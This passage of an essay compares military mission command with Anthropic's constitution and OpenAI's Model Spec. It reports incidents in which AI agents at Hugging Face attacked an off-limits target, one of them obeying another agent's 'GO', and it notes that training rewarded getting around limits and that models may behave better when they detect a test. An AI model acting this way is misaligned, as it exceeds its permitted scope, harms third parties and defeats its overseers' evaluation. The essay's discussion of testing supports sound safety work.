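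Anthropic's constitution for Claude comes closest to Krulak's approach. It generally relies on good values and judgement rather than strict rules, on the grounds that rules cannot cover every situation and that a model trained to follow a rule where it makes no sense may learn the wrong lesson about itself. But it also lists a few things Claude must never do, such as helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties, and it gives very high priority to not undermining human oversight. It advises Claude to consider asking for confirmation just before a destructive action, when the delay is most likely to be worthwhile. Like McChrystal's directive, it combines a few firm limits with an explanation of what the author wants.

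OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, relies more on a chain of command. OpenAI's own rules come first, then instructions from the developer who builds a product, then those from the user. Text that a model finds while using tools has no authority of its own. The September 2025 version also covers agents working on long tasks. They should stay within an agreed scope, which sets out what they may do, which side effects are acceptable and when they must check with a person or stop. The two documents overlap a good deal, since OpenAI also asks its models to consider what people really intend.

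By these standards, the agents at Hugging Face misbehaved, and the one that obeyed another agent's "GO" was following a message with no authority. Payne worried that a machine would not understand its commander's intent, but many of these agents knew that the target was off limits and attacked it anyway, so a clearer statement of what OpenAI wanted would have helped little. Mission command requires subordinates to share the commander's aim as well as know it, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its training sometimes rewarded agents for getting around limits.

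The case is a poor test of how well a model can learn restraint, because OpenAI had left out its usual safeguards and trained the research model to be persistent. It therefore does not show that training an AI's judgement is hopeless. The breaches by Anthropic's models are more troubling for an approach based on judgement, though the company blamed badly configured tests.

AI companies can measure the effects of training much better than armies have. In an afternoon, a company can put a model through the same roadblock scenario 10,000 times, changing one detail each time, and repeat the exercise after training the model in ethics, which no army can do with a corporal. The company can include impossible tasks, broken permissions and messages from other agents urging an attack, and count how often the model stops and asks. The results will look too good if the model detects the test and behaves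 better than it would at work, so the company also has to compare them with records of its agents in ordinary use.
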